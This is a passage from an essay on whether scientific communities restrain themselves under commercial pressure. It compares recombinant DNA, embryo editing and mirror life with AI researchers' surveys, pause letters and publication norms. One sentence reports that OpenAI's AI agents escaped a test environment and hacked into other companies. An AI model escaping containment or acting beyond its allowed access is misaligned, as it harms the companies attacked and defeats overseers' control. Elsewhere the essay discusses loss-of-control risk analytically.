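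The organisations behind the ten-year call have not changed their position. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated it that November, after news reports about start-ups that hoped to make heritable editing acceptable. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, restated the case the following August, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical and governance questions. There is no credible international oversight of the practice, and *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, and Emily Packard Dawson want standards backed by such oversight.

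National rules can also change. South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, and some readers took the section as permission. The council withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026, the start of a wider consultation on whether the country should ever allow the practice, and for what purposes.

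## Whether restraint in biology survived commercial interest

Berg warned that it would be too late to agree on rules once corporate scientists dominated a field. Commercial interest in recombinant DNA predated the 1974 moratorium, and companies were at work before NIH issued its Guidelines. This happened even though most of the biologists who paused their work were in public institutions, which seemed to protect them from the problem Berg described.

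### A patent application during the pause

In May 1974, two months before the letter that called for the moratorium, the *New York Times* reported that scientists in California had copied animal genes in bacteria. John Morrow, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, had done the work with Cohen and Boyer. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the article raised the possibility of using bacteria to produce insulin for diabetics, and that Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, noticed it. Reimers persuaded a hesitant Cohen that universities should not leave the profits from their research to industry.

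Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during a moratorium that both named inventors had publicly supported. Stanford could not have waited for the Asilomar conference, because American inventors had a year from first publication to apply and the first paper had appeared the previous November. The application didn't breach the moratorium, which covered two types of experiment, but it gave Stanford a financial interest in the work resuming.

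Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety, and most people at Asilomar seem not to have known about it. Robert Helling, a co-author of one of the papers behind the patent, recalled asking Cohen about it there and getting no answer. Helling and Morrow refused to sign away their claims to the invention. Cohen said he would not profit personally. In June 1976, after other scientists had criticised him, he told Reimers he would not object if Stanford dropped the patent.

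Stanford kept its patent application and now argued that, as the patent holder, it could require companies that licensed the technique to follow NIH's rules. A company that broke the rules might lose its licence, so Stanford would have had some of the power over companies that NIH had over universities. Yi finds little evidence that the patent regulated anybody's work in practice.

### The race to clone insulin

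Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the Guidelines came out. The Guidelines therefore applied from the start to a field that had a company in it, although Genentech was tiny at first. It received $100,000 from the investment firm Kleiner-Perkins and spent it on insulin research in Boyer's university laboratory in San Francisco. Its rivals were Howard Goodman's group at the same university and Walter Gilbert's at Harvard. Diabetics then relied on insulin from pigs and cattle, so human insulin made by bacteria was likely to have a large market.

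Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, and Boyer did not want to work in one. In February 1977 he contacted Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, DNA chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, about building an insulin gene from chemicals instead. An artificial gene contained only what the chemists had put there, so it could not carry the hidden viruses that worried NIH. Riggs later said that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan".

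Genentech first tried the method on somatostatin, a human hormone smaller than insulin, and announced its success in December 1977. It announced that it had produced human insulin in September 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech. Gilbert's group, which had been caught up in the Cambridge controversy, ended up cloning rat genes in a P4 laboratory in Britain.

*Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) argues that Genentech's success owed much to having different goals from the university departments it was racing. The company needed a protein to sell, and it could make one with an artificial gene. Academics also wanted to understand how the natural gene worked, and they could not learn that from an artificial one. The rules therefore obstructed the academics more than the company. Genentech could follow them and still make large profits because they restricted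 a method without forbidding the product.

The known breach in the insulin race happened in Goodman's university laboratory, where Axel Ullrich used an uncertified plasmid that was easier to work with than the permitted ones. According to Cook-Deegan, NIH's committee met quarterly, while the scientists worked day and night as they neared the finish. Janet Hopson, who observed Boyer's laboratory for *Smithsonian* magazine, wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". David Martin, another scientist at the university, complained of "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab".

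But commerce may not have been the main cause. The first person to clone a mammalian gene would have been famous even without a patent. Ullrich's colleague Peter Seeburg used the same plasmid to clone the gene for growth hormone, which suggests that confusion about the rules, or indifference to them, was common in the laboratory. The hope of making a profit or being first favoured speed, and there is no way to separate the effects of these two motives in this episode.

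Later events show the effect of money more clearly. In May 1977 Goodman and his colleague William Rutter announced the cloned insulin gene at a press conference without mentioning the breach. The University of California patented the work and eventually fought Eli Lilly in court over the patent. Lawyers obtained documents and testimony that NIH and the university had missed in their own investigations, and in December 1995 a federal judge ruled against the university, partly because of this evidence. An appeal court overturned the finding of misconduct in 1997 but held the patent's claims invalid for other reasons. Lilly, a commercial opponent, had examined the breach more thoroughly than NIH, the funder, but eighteen years later, when it was too late to prevent anything.

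### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

NIH could not withhold grants from companies that had none. In 1977 the Coalition for Responsible Genetics argued that private work would escape the Guidelines and that commercial interests would undermine them. Yet Johnson (1982) reported in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most industries had decided to comply voluntarily.

A company that joined NIH's voluntary scheme set up a biosafety committee like a university's and sent NIH details of the committee's members. The company could ask NIH to certify the bacteria it used and to review its plans. NIH agreed to protect the company's trade secrets.

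Manufacturing caused the most difficulty, because the rules limited cultures to 10 litres unless NIH granted an exemption. The Office of Technology Assessment (1981), in *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, explained that a company's application for an exemption had to include the registration document it had filed with its biosafety committee. NIH staff might inspect the factory, but only to gather information that would improve their advice. The NIH committee that judged these industrial plans had no expert on fermentation, the process of growing microbes in bulk, until January 1981.

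The same office, which advised Congress, found no evidence that any company had broken the rules. This is only weak evidence that companies complied, since NIH had no authority to police them. Even for federally funded laboratories, the office would not draw a firm conclusion from the small number of known violations, which might mean either that people were following the rules or that nobody was catching those who weren't.

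Still, companies had good reasons to comply with the voluntary Guidelines. One was negligence law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness. If an engineered microbe had injured someone, a court would have looked first to the Guidelines to decide what counted as reasonable care. A company that had ignored them would almost certainly have been found negligent if the victim could show that its microbe caused the injury. The threat of a lawsuit was an imperfect deterrent, because a microbe might be impossible to trace to its source, and a company facing claims from a catastrophe could go bankrupt.

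Some places also required private laboratories to comply with the Guidelines. Berkeley, where the biotechnology company Cetus had started, did so by ordinance, and the states of Maryland and New York passed broader laws. Companies also faced the prospect of a federal statute. Some bills in the late 1970s would have created licences for laboratories. Another, introduced in January 1980, would have made everyone not covered by the Guidelines notify the government of their genetic engineering work. Congress did not act on it, but a scandal at a company would have helped its supporters.

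In 1977, the Commerce Department offered to process private institutions' patent applications faster if they certified that they were complying, at least in part, with the Guidelines. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, an official explanation of the plan, acknowledged that no statute allowed the government to impose the Guidelines on these institutions. The department suspended the offer within months.

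In the earlier inequality, the gain from a breach (*b*) was small, because companies could sell insulin without breaking the rules. The possible loss (*s*) included ruinous lawsuits and a permanent law. Professional habit probably mattered too, since many of the companies' scientists came from universities that already followed the Guidelines. But the companies' record is poor evidence that an industry will restrain itself when courts and legislators pose no threat, or when the rules forbid what it wants to sell.

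### Whether money loosened the rules

NIH's rules became much weaker between 1978 and 1982, just as investors were becoming interested in biotechnology. If companies caused this, they had less need to break the rules. Susan Wright, a historian of science, makes the fullest case that they did in *Molecular Politics* (1994), which compares the United States with Britain. She argues that scientists at Asilomar defined the problem as technical, which kept decisions with people who wanted the research to go ahead. In her account, the controls weakened as corporate investment grew and a commercial ethos spread among biologists, and governments eventually dismantled them.

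Her most damaging evidence comes from transcripts of a meeting where scientists planned a test of the hazards. According to Grist, they chose weakened bacteria that were unlikely to do harm, although one participant admitted that known pathogens would make more scientific sense. Another said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist adds that even the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumours. The researchers who ran the experiments found the results reassuring, because tumour-virus DNA inside bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself.

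The transcripts show that when participants designed the test, they thought about how the result would look, but not that companies influenced the participants. Those who spoke of getting on with their work quickly were worried about their own experiments, and academics without a share in any company had that motive too.

The rival explanation is that NIH relaxed its rules because the feared hazards did not appear. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of experiments, many of them inconceivable in 1975, without any documented harm to public health. Both had helped raise the alarm, so they had no obvious motive to show it was mistaken, though they did want Asilomar to look like a success. Their account is strong evidence that relaxing the rules was safe, but weaker evidence of why NIH relaxed them when it did, because most of those experiments came later.

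The dates fit both explanations. NIH made its first large revision of its guidelines in December 1978, when Genentech had only just produced insulin. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of all studies used. That June the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent living organisms. In November NIH stopped requiring universities to file an agreement for each of the riskier experiments, which more or less ended central monitoring. In July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12. Scientists had studied K-12 more thoroughly than any other strain, and it was also very convenient for industry.

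NIH removed controls fastest where the evidence was most reassuring, but it kept others. In April 1981 Baltimore and a colleague, Allan Campbell, proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 NIH's committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and to require prior review of certain experiments. If profit alone had decided the matter, the committee would have had little reason to keep these requirements.

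Companies also had less to gain from looser rules than universities did, because the rules did not formally bind them. They still gained something, because courts and some local governments used NIH's standards. NIH also had its own reasons for withdrawing. Its director said in June 1980 that the agency must avoid the role of regulator, which fit poorly with its mission to promote research.

Yi holds commerce partly responsible, arguing that deregulation and private ownership of genetic research gained political support together and that both contributed to the relaxation of the rules. This seems about right. Evidence of safety made relaxing the rules defensible, while money and academic impatience probably made it happen sooner. Wright's account is most persuasive about the questions people stopped asking, such as who should control the technology. But because the danger turned out to be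 slight, we cannot learn from the case of recombinant DNA what a profitable industry would have done about a real danger.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Recombinant DNA companies could comply and still sell their products, but companies that hope to produce genome-edited children cannot, because most of the field has agreed not to create such children.

Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, is testing its gene-repair technique on cells in the laboratory. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported in September that the company hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. In 2025, its founder and chief executive, Cathy Tie, co-founded Manhattan Genomics, another New York company interested in correcting such genes.

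Preventive, in San Francisco, was the best-funded embryo-editing start-up to emerge in 2025, with about $30 million in announced funding. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, trained in Doudna's laboratory. The company said it would first study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and would publish its results whether or not they were favourable. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked for places that allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. Press reports have also linked Bootstrap Bio, a Californian start-up interested in enhancing children as well as preventing disease, with Honduras.

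Funder rules and journal norms have little influence on companies that rely on private investment and want customers. Professional standing still matters because the companies need skilled embryologists and geneticists, but a few willing specialists may be enough.

The main scientific objection has been that editing is not yet safe. The start-ups say they accept this objection, and Origin Genomics presents itself as trying to answer it. A norm against editing until it is safe is easier to agree on than a permanent one, but it gives a company a target. If a company's experiments persuaded enough scientists that editing was safe, those who object for other reasons would have to defend the norm without its most widely accepted justification. The company would also have paid for the evidence and would have a strong interest in how people interpreted it.

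Scientific societies have responded mainly by asking governments for stronger bans, as in the 2025 call for a ten-year moratorium. One of the call's sponsors represents gene and cell therapy companies, which a scandal over edited babies could hurt. Commercial interest therefore supports restraint among established companies, which have products to protect, but opposes it among the start-ups, which have almost nothing to sell unless the restraint ends.

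US regulators have little room to respond, because no trial can be lawful while Congress keeps renewing the rider on the FDA's budget. This makes other countries attractive, as Mexico was to the New York doctor who carried out mitochondrial replacement there.

None of the start-ups is publicly known to have begun a pregnancy with an edited embryo. It is too early to count this as restraint, because the companies are young, the technique is still unreliable and they face legal barriers at home. It would be much better evidence of restraint if a company had a reliable technique and a country willing to host it, but still held back because other biologists objected.

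### A warning before there was a product

Biologists who work on mirror life raised the alarm at an earlier stage. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it either. If it found enough to eat, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

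In December 2024, 38 scientists set out these dangers in *Science* and an accompanying technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the danger was not extraordinary, and asked funders not to support attempts. They thought building one was at least a decade away. Some had a personal stake, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

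Like Berg in 1971, Adamala dropped her own experiments after talking to colleagues about the risks. But Berg's experiment was nearly ready, and Mertz's discovery soon made the technique easy for others, whereas a mirror cell would take years of difficult and expensive work. Funders therefore have an unusually good chance to stop it, and a scientist who renounces it gives up only a distant prospect.

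No company was selling mirror organisms or close to doing so. Mirror molecules, however, may have considerable commercial value, because the body breaks them down slowly and they could make longer-lasting drugs. The scientists who warned against mirror organisms did not ask anyone to stop making mirror molecules. The restriction they proposed would cost industry little, which made agreement easier. For the same reason, the agreement is little evidence of how industry would respond to a costly restriction.

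The steps in between are harder to agree on. A ribosome is the machinery that a cell uses to make proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell, and scientists have disagreed about whether a prohibition should cover it. If mirror drugs become profitable before they settle this, biologists will have to ask companies to give up something valuable, as opponents of embryo editing already do.

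### Timing, money and sanctions

Berg's warning is too strong if it means that restraint collapses once an industry arrives. Companies have been present since the NIH Guidelines began, and as far as anyone knows they have mostly followed them. The warning is more useful as advice about when to begin. Scientists wrote the first rules for recombinant DNA while Genentech had almost no money, and companies then had a standard to follow. The mirror life scientists have started even earlier. Biologists also objected to embryo editing years before the start-ups appeared, but this did not deter investors. An early norm may help shape an industry that can work within it, but it does not prevent people from founding a company to overturn it.

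The effect of commercial interest on restraint seems to depend on what a company must give up to comply. Genentech could change its method and keep its product. An embryo-editing company would have to give up its plan to make children. A frontier AI company would be closer to Genentech's position if the field asked it to take precautions, and closer to the embryo-editing company's if the field asked it not to build its next model.

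None of the three cases shows biologists punishing a company on their own. Pressure on recombinant DNA companies came largely from courts, local governments and the possibility of legislation. American embryo-editing companies face a law that their critics did not write. Nobody has yet had to enforce the warning about mirror life against a company.

Three cases can't establish much more than this. They differ in when the rules came, how much money was at stake, what penalties existed and how dangerous the work really was. Even if each factor could take only two values, there would be 16 combinations, and three cases can cover at most three. Two of the cases are also unfinished. People remember recombinant DNA partly because it ended well, and a comparison based on famous successes will make restraint look easier than it is.

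A decisive test of restraint would need a dangerous, profitable product that companies knew how to make and that only scientists forbade. Recombinant DNA turned out not to be very dangerous, and nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. Embryo editing may come closest if the technique becomes reliable and a country with customers and clinics permits it.

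## Whether AI researchers agree enough to set norms for one another

In 1974 biologists could recognise a breach of their moratorium because Berg's committee had named the two types of experiment it covered. AI researchers have no such list. They disagree about which dangers are serious, so they also disagree about what to give up. The largest surveys show wide disagreement, but most of their respondents do not train frontier models.

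### What the surveys asked

The most quoted figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those they reached. They asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered this question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Half of them said 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

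The share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Most therefore did not prefer a slowdown, even though the assumption removed the usual objection that rivals would carry on regardless.

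A larger survey found less alarm. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is based on invitations sent to 99,516 researchers who had published on AI, in June and July 2024. It reports a response rate of 7.6% and analyses 4,260 answers. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Some 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Opinion on speed was again split, with four in ten respondents opposed to developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% in favour (Tech Brew, 2025).

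The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Asking people for their single greatest worry leaves out their other worries, and asking about extinction brings it up with people who might never have mentioned it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 survey because of its framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Margaret Mitchell, who studies AI ethics, noted that the survey had left out AI ethics conferences.

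Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered almost the same extinction question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend a debate on extinction are an extreme case, but when more than four in five researchers don't respond to an invitation, those who do may also be unusual.

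Both surveys predate July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion has probably moved towards caution. But that figure combines researchers who would slow development with those who would stop it, and asking a colleague to slow down is very different from asking them to stop.

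### Three sets of fears

Some researchers mainly fear losing control of AI systems that become more capable than people. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several personal estimates of the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would not be sensible, because they cover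 different periods and assume different responses.

Much of this fear depends on how fast AI could improve once it automates AI research, and forecasters disagree about that too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

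Other researchers put present harms first, such as disinformation, biased decisions and the power of a few companies. Nearly a quarter of the answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected concerned how people use AI, and women were twice as likely as men to name bias. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a six-month pause. Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written a well-known critique of language models, objected that FLI's letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected people whom AI was already harming. They wanted companies to be more transparent and accountable, but a pause on training larger models would do nothing about a biased hiring system already on sale.

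A third group thinks slowing down is the greater danger. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two prominent machine learning researchers, argued against the pause proposed in 2023 because it would delay benefits in medicine and education. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. Others apply the inevitability argument to countries and worry about losing to China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's reply to calls for a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

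Many researchers also believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% agreed that it is and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% compared with 1%). Believing that a technology will come anyway seems to encourage haste, even in a group that is more afraid of it.

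AI researchers agree on some things. Two-thirds of respondents to the same survey thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, and more than 65% wanted some limit on the data that companies train on, with little difference between industry and universities. Allan Dafoe and others had earlier surveyed 524 authors at two leading conferences, who placed high trust in scientific organisations to shape AI. A majority supported reviewing the possible harms of research before publication, and respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons. AI researchers can therefore agree not to do some kinds of work, but they have not agreed to stop training more capable models.

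### What signers promised

Public statements about AI have attracted far more signatures than the biologists' 1974 letter, which had eleven. They differ in what their signers demanded and who would have to act on it.

| Statement | Main point | Who would have to act | What signers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA letter, 1974 | Defer two types of experiment | Scientists, including the signers | Those experiments |
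| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | 23 voluntary principles for beneficial AI | AI developers in general | Nothing specific |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI companies, or governments if they refused | Nothing, unless they trained such systems |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Governments, in practice | Nothing specific |
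| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop the tools needed for a slowdown | The US government | Nothing |
| Center for AI Safety statement, November 2026 | Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" | Anthropic and those who judge it | Nothing specific |

The 2017 principles had the widest agreement within the field. FLI kept only those that at least 90% of the conference participants supported. They included cooperation between teams to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on AI that could improve itself. But Blue and Hogan found many of the principles vague or inconsistent. The first, for example, contrasted "beneficial" intelligence with "undirected" intelligence, although something undirected can still be beneficial. Researchers cannot easily tell when a colleague has broken a rule that is vague or inconsistent.

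Biologists paused first and used the time to write rules, whereas FLI published its principles six years before it asked for a pause. The request came a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, when several companies were already competing to sell such models. Elon Musk signed it and announced a new AI company, xAI, within four months.

FLI's 2025 statement called for a longer restriction, a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The signers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. This showed how far the concern had spread, but most of the signers could not have built superintelligence themselves.

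The November 2026 statement relied on reputation instead. Its signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, they included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI developed faster. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that organised the statement, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. People who disagree about how fast to go can still agree that a company is inconsistent, but they are unlikely to agree on what it should do. Safety researchers might want Anthropic to stop building self-improving AI, while accelerationists might want it to continue without worrying about the risks.

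AI researchers did bind themselves in one case, when thousands signed a 2018 Future of Life Institute pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Few of them were building such weapons, so most gave up little by signing, much as most biologists give up little by renouncing heritable genome editing.

### A closer look at *Pacing the Frontier*

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were all employees of frontier AI companies, a group the earlier letters had mostly failed to reach. They numbered 1,386 by mid-September, up from 1,171 in late July. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, Anthropic's chief science officer, and the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

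The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Even if the US government had agreed immediately, other governments would have had to join, someone would have had to develop the tools, and someone would then have had to decide to use them. The signers had not promised to change their own work in the meantime.

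Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to check that everyone did. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*), so signing was a poor test of whether OpenAI's employees would defy the company.

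The signers of the 1974 letter postponed their own experiments. Most of the 1,386 employees could not cancel a training run, but Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Ilya Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, and a chief scientist has considerable influence over what a company trains. The employees cited "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country as the reason for not slowing down alone. Biologists had rivals too, but a seven-month delay did not threaten their livelihoods or billions of dollars of investment.

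Although competition explains why the signers did not promise to stop alone, it does not explain why none of them promised, in the statement itself, to stop if the others did. Such a promise would take effect only when they were in much less danger of being left behind. The signers also did not name a kind of training run, a level of capability or a date, so colleagues would not know when to object.

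The statement is closer to Singer and Söll's letter of 1973, which also did not ask anyone to stop work but led to the moratorium within about a year. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly to create common knowledge: signers would know that others shared their concern and that the others knew it too. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September, hoping that voluntary slowing would become normal practice until there were shared safety standards. In *AI面临失控？*, a report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, 杨 set this beside OpenAI's stated aim of building a truly automated AI researcher in less than two years.

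*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, describes a stronger commitment, modelled partly on the biologists who gave up work on mirror life. Each researcher would promise to stop capability work for a set number of months if a set number of colleagues at every frontier company promised the same. A website would publish running totals but keep names secret until enough people had signed. Researchers could then take leave, walk out or refuse all work except safety work.

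This would spare them from acting alone, but it would not protect them afterwards. Anyone who walked out could be fired, and those on a common type of American visa would then have about 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers at Chinese companies might face worse. A walkout's effect would also be limited. One reader objected that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers, and the proposal's author agreed that the chance for staff to have a large effect might be closing. The author did not launch the pledge, so nobody knows how many would have signed.

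### Norms that researchers tried on one another

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to change how AI researchers publish. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. Researchers normally released their models, but OpenAI published only a small version of this one. It feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI meant the delay partly as an experiment that other laboratories might copy.

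Some researchers thought OpenAI was being responsible, and others accused it of seeking publicity or of abandoning openness over a model that was not very dangerous. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tried to reproduce the full model and planned to release the result, but after talking to OpenAI and others he decided against it because he did not want to undermine a norm of caution. That August two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version, which took about $50,000 of computing. Leahy had been persuaded to hold back, but this one release was enough to defeat the delay, a small-scale example of the unilateralist's curse.

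Staged release has survived anyway. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through a controlled service, which suited its business as well as its caution. In 2026 it limited the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability, and Anthropic likewise restricted access to Mythos. But government pressure contributed to some of that year's restrictions. According to Nolan, OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after US officials became concerned about the model's capabilities. Staged release also limits only who can use a model after training, not what a company trains or uses internally.

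Conferences have more formal power, because AI researchers build their careers on getting papers accepted at a few large ones. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical review, and the organisers could reject it on ethical grounds whatever its technical merit. Biology journals use the same kind of norm, but the NeurIPS statement had authors judging their own work, usually after finishing it, and many had no training in predicting social effects.

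In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate mandatory statement with a checklist that includes questions about harms and safeguards. It kept ethical review for papers that reviewers flag, and later adopted a code of ethics. Under its 2025 rules, a missing checklist was grounds for rejection without review, but a paper would not normally be rejected because its author admitted a possible harm. The International Conference on Machine Learning has required impact statements since 2024, but it gives authors who see nothing to discuss a standard sentence stating that the work may have many consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

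These rules have probably made researchers more careful about consent, privacy and the data they use, where a reviewer can point to a specific fault. They have not produced a list of forbidden experiments. By 2026 conferences could reject a paper for breaking a rule about research conduct, but they had no agreed rule against building a more capable model. They also could not reject work that a company never submitted.

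### Whether division is the main obstacle

Biologists in the 1970s were less united than people making this comparison tend to assume. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, feared that moving genes between unrelated species would breach barriers that evolution had created. Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped to reveal the structure of DNA, warned in 1976 that nobody could recall a new form of life once it was released. The activist group Science for the People objected to scientists writing their own rules and worried about laboratory workers and the social uses of genetics. At Harvard, the Nobel laureate George Wald and the biologist Ruth Hubbard opposed a laboratory that their colleagues wanted to build. Lederberg and Watson, by contrast, had both resisted strict rules at Asilomar. Biologists thus had counterparts to all three groups in AI: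 people who feared a catastrophe, people who cared more about power and social harm, and people who thought restraint was the real danger.

The moratorium survived these disagreements because it was narrow and short, and NIH's rules could restrain even people who thought the dangers were imaginary, such as Charles Thomas at Harvard. A field can therefore restrain members who disagree if enough of its members agree on a first step and someone can then penalise those who break the rules.

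In 2017, at least 90% of the participants at the Future of Life Institute's conference supported a principle of cooperating to avoid cutting corners on safety, which carried no penalty for violations. Nine years later, employees of the leading companies complained of the competitive pressure that such cooperation was supposed to relieve. The participants did not represent the whole field, and the principle was vague, but more agreement would not obviously have made it effective.

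The invented company from the earlier example illustrates the same point. It stood to gain $2 billion from releasing a model and to lose $200 million in staff and customers if its peers objected. Suppose the loss was that small because only half the field objected, and that unanimous disapproval would double it to $400 million. Even if the company were certain to be caught, it would lose only a fifth of what it gained.

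That makes the lack of sanctions the larger obstacle, though division among researchers makes sanctions harder to create. Legislators and funders can more easily ignore a field that sends them conflicting advice, and an engineer whom one group shuns can find work with another. Companies cannot easily replace frontier researchers, so if enough of them agreed to refuse work on a clearly defined training run, their agreement would itself be a sanction. Surveys of the whole field are weak evidence of whether this could happen. More than three-quarters of respondents to the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues worked in universities or research organisations, so a frontier company would lose no staff even if all of them came to favour a pause.

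## What industry control of frontier AI does to journals, funders and dissent

University researchers write most AI papers, but companies build nearly all the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Industry built 87 of them on its own and academia built one. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. It favours models that advanced the state of the art or drew many citations, so it reflects the frontier and does not count everything universities make.

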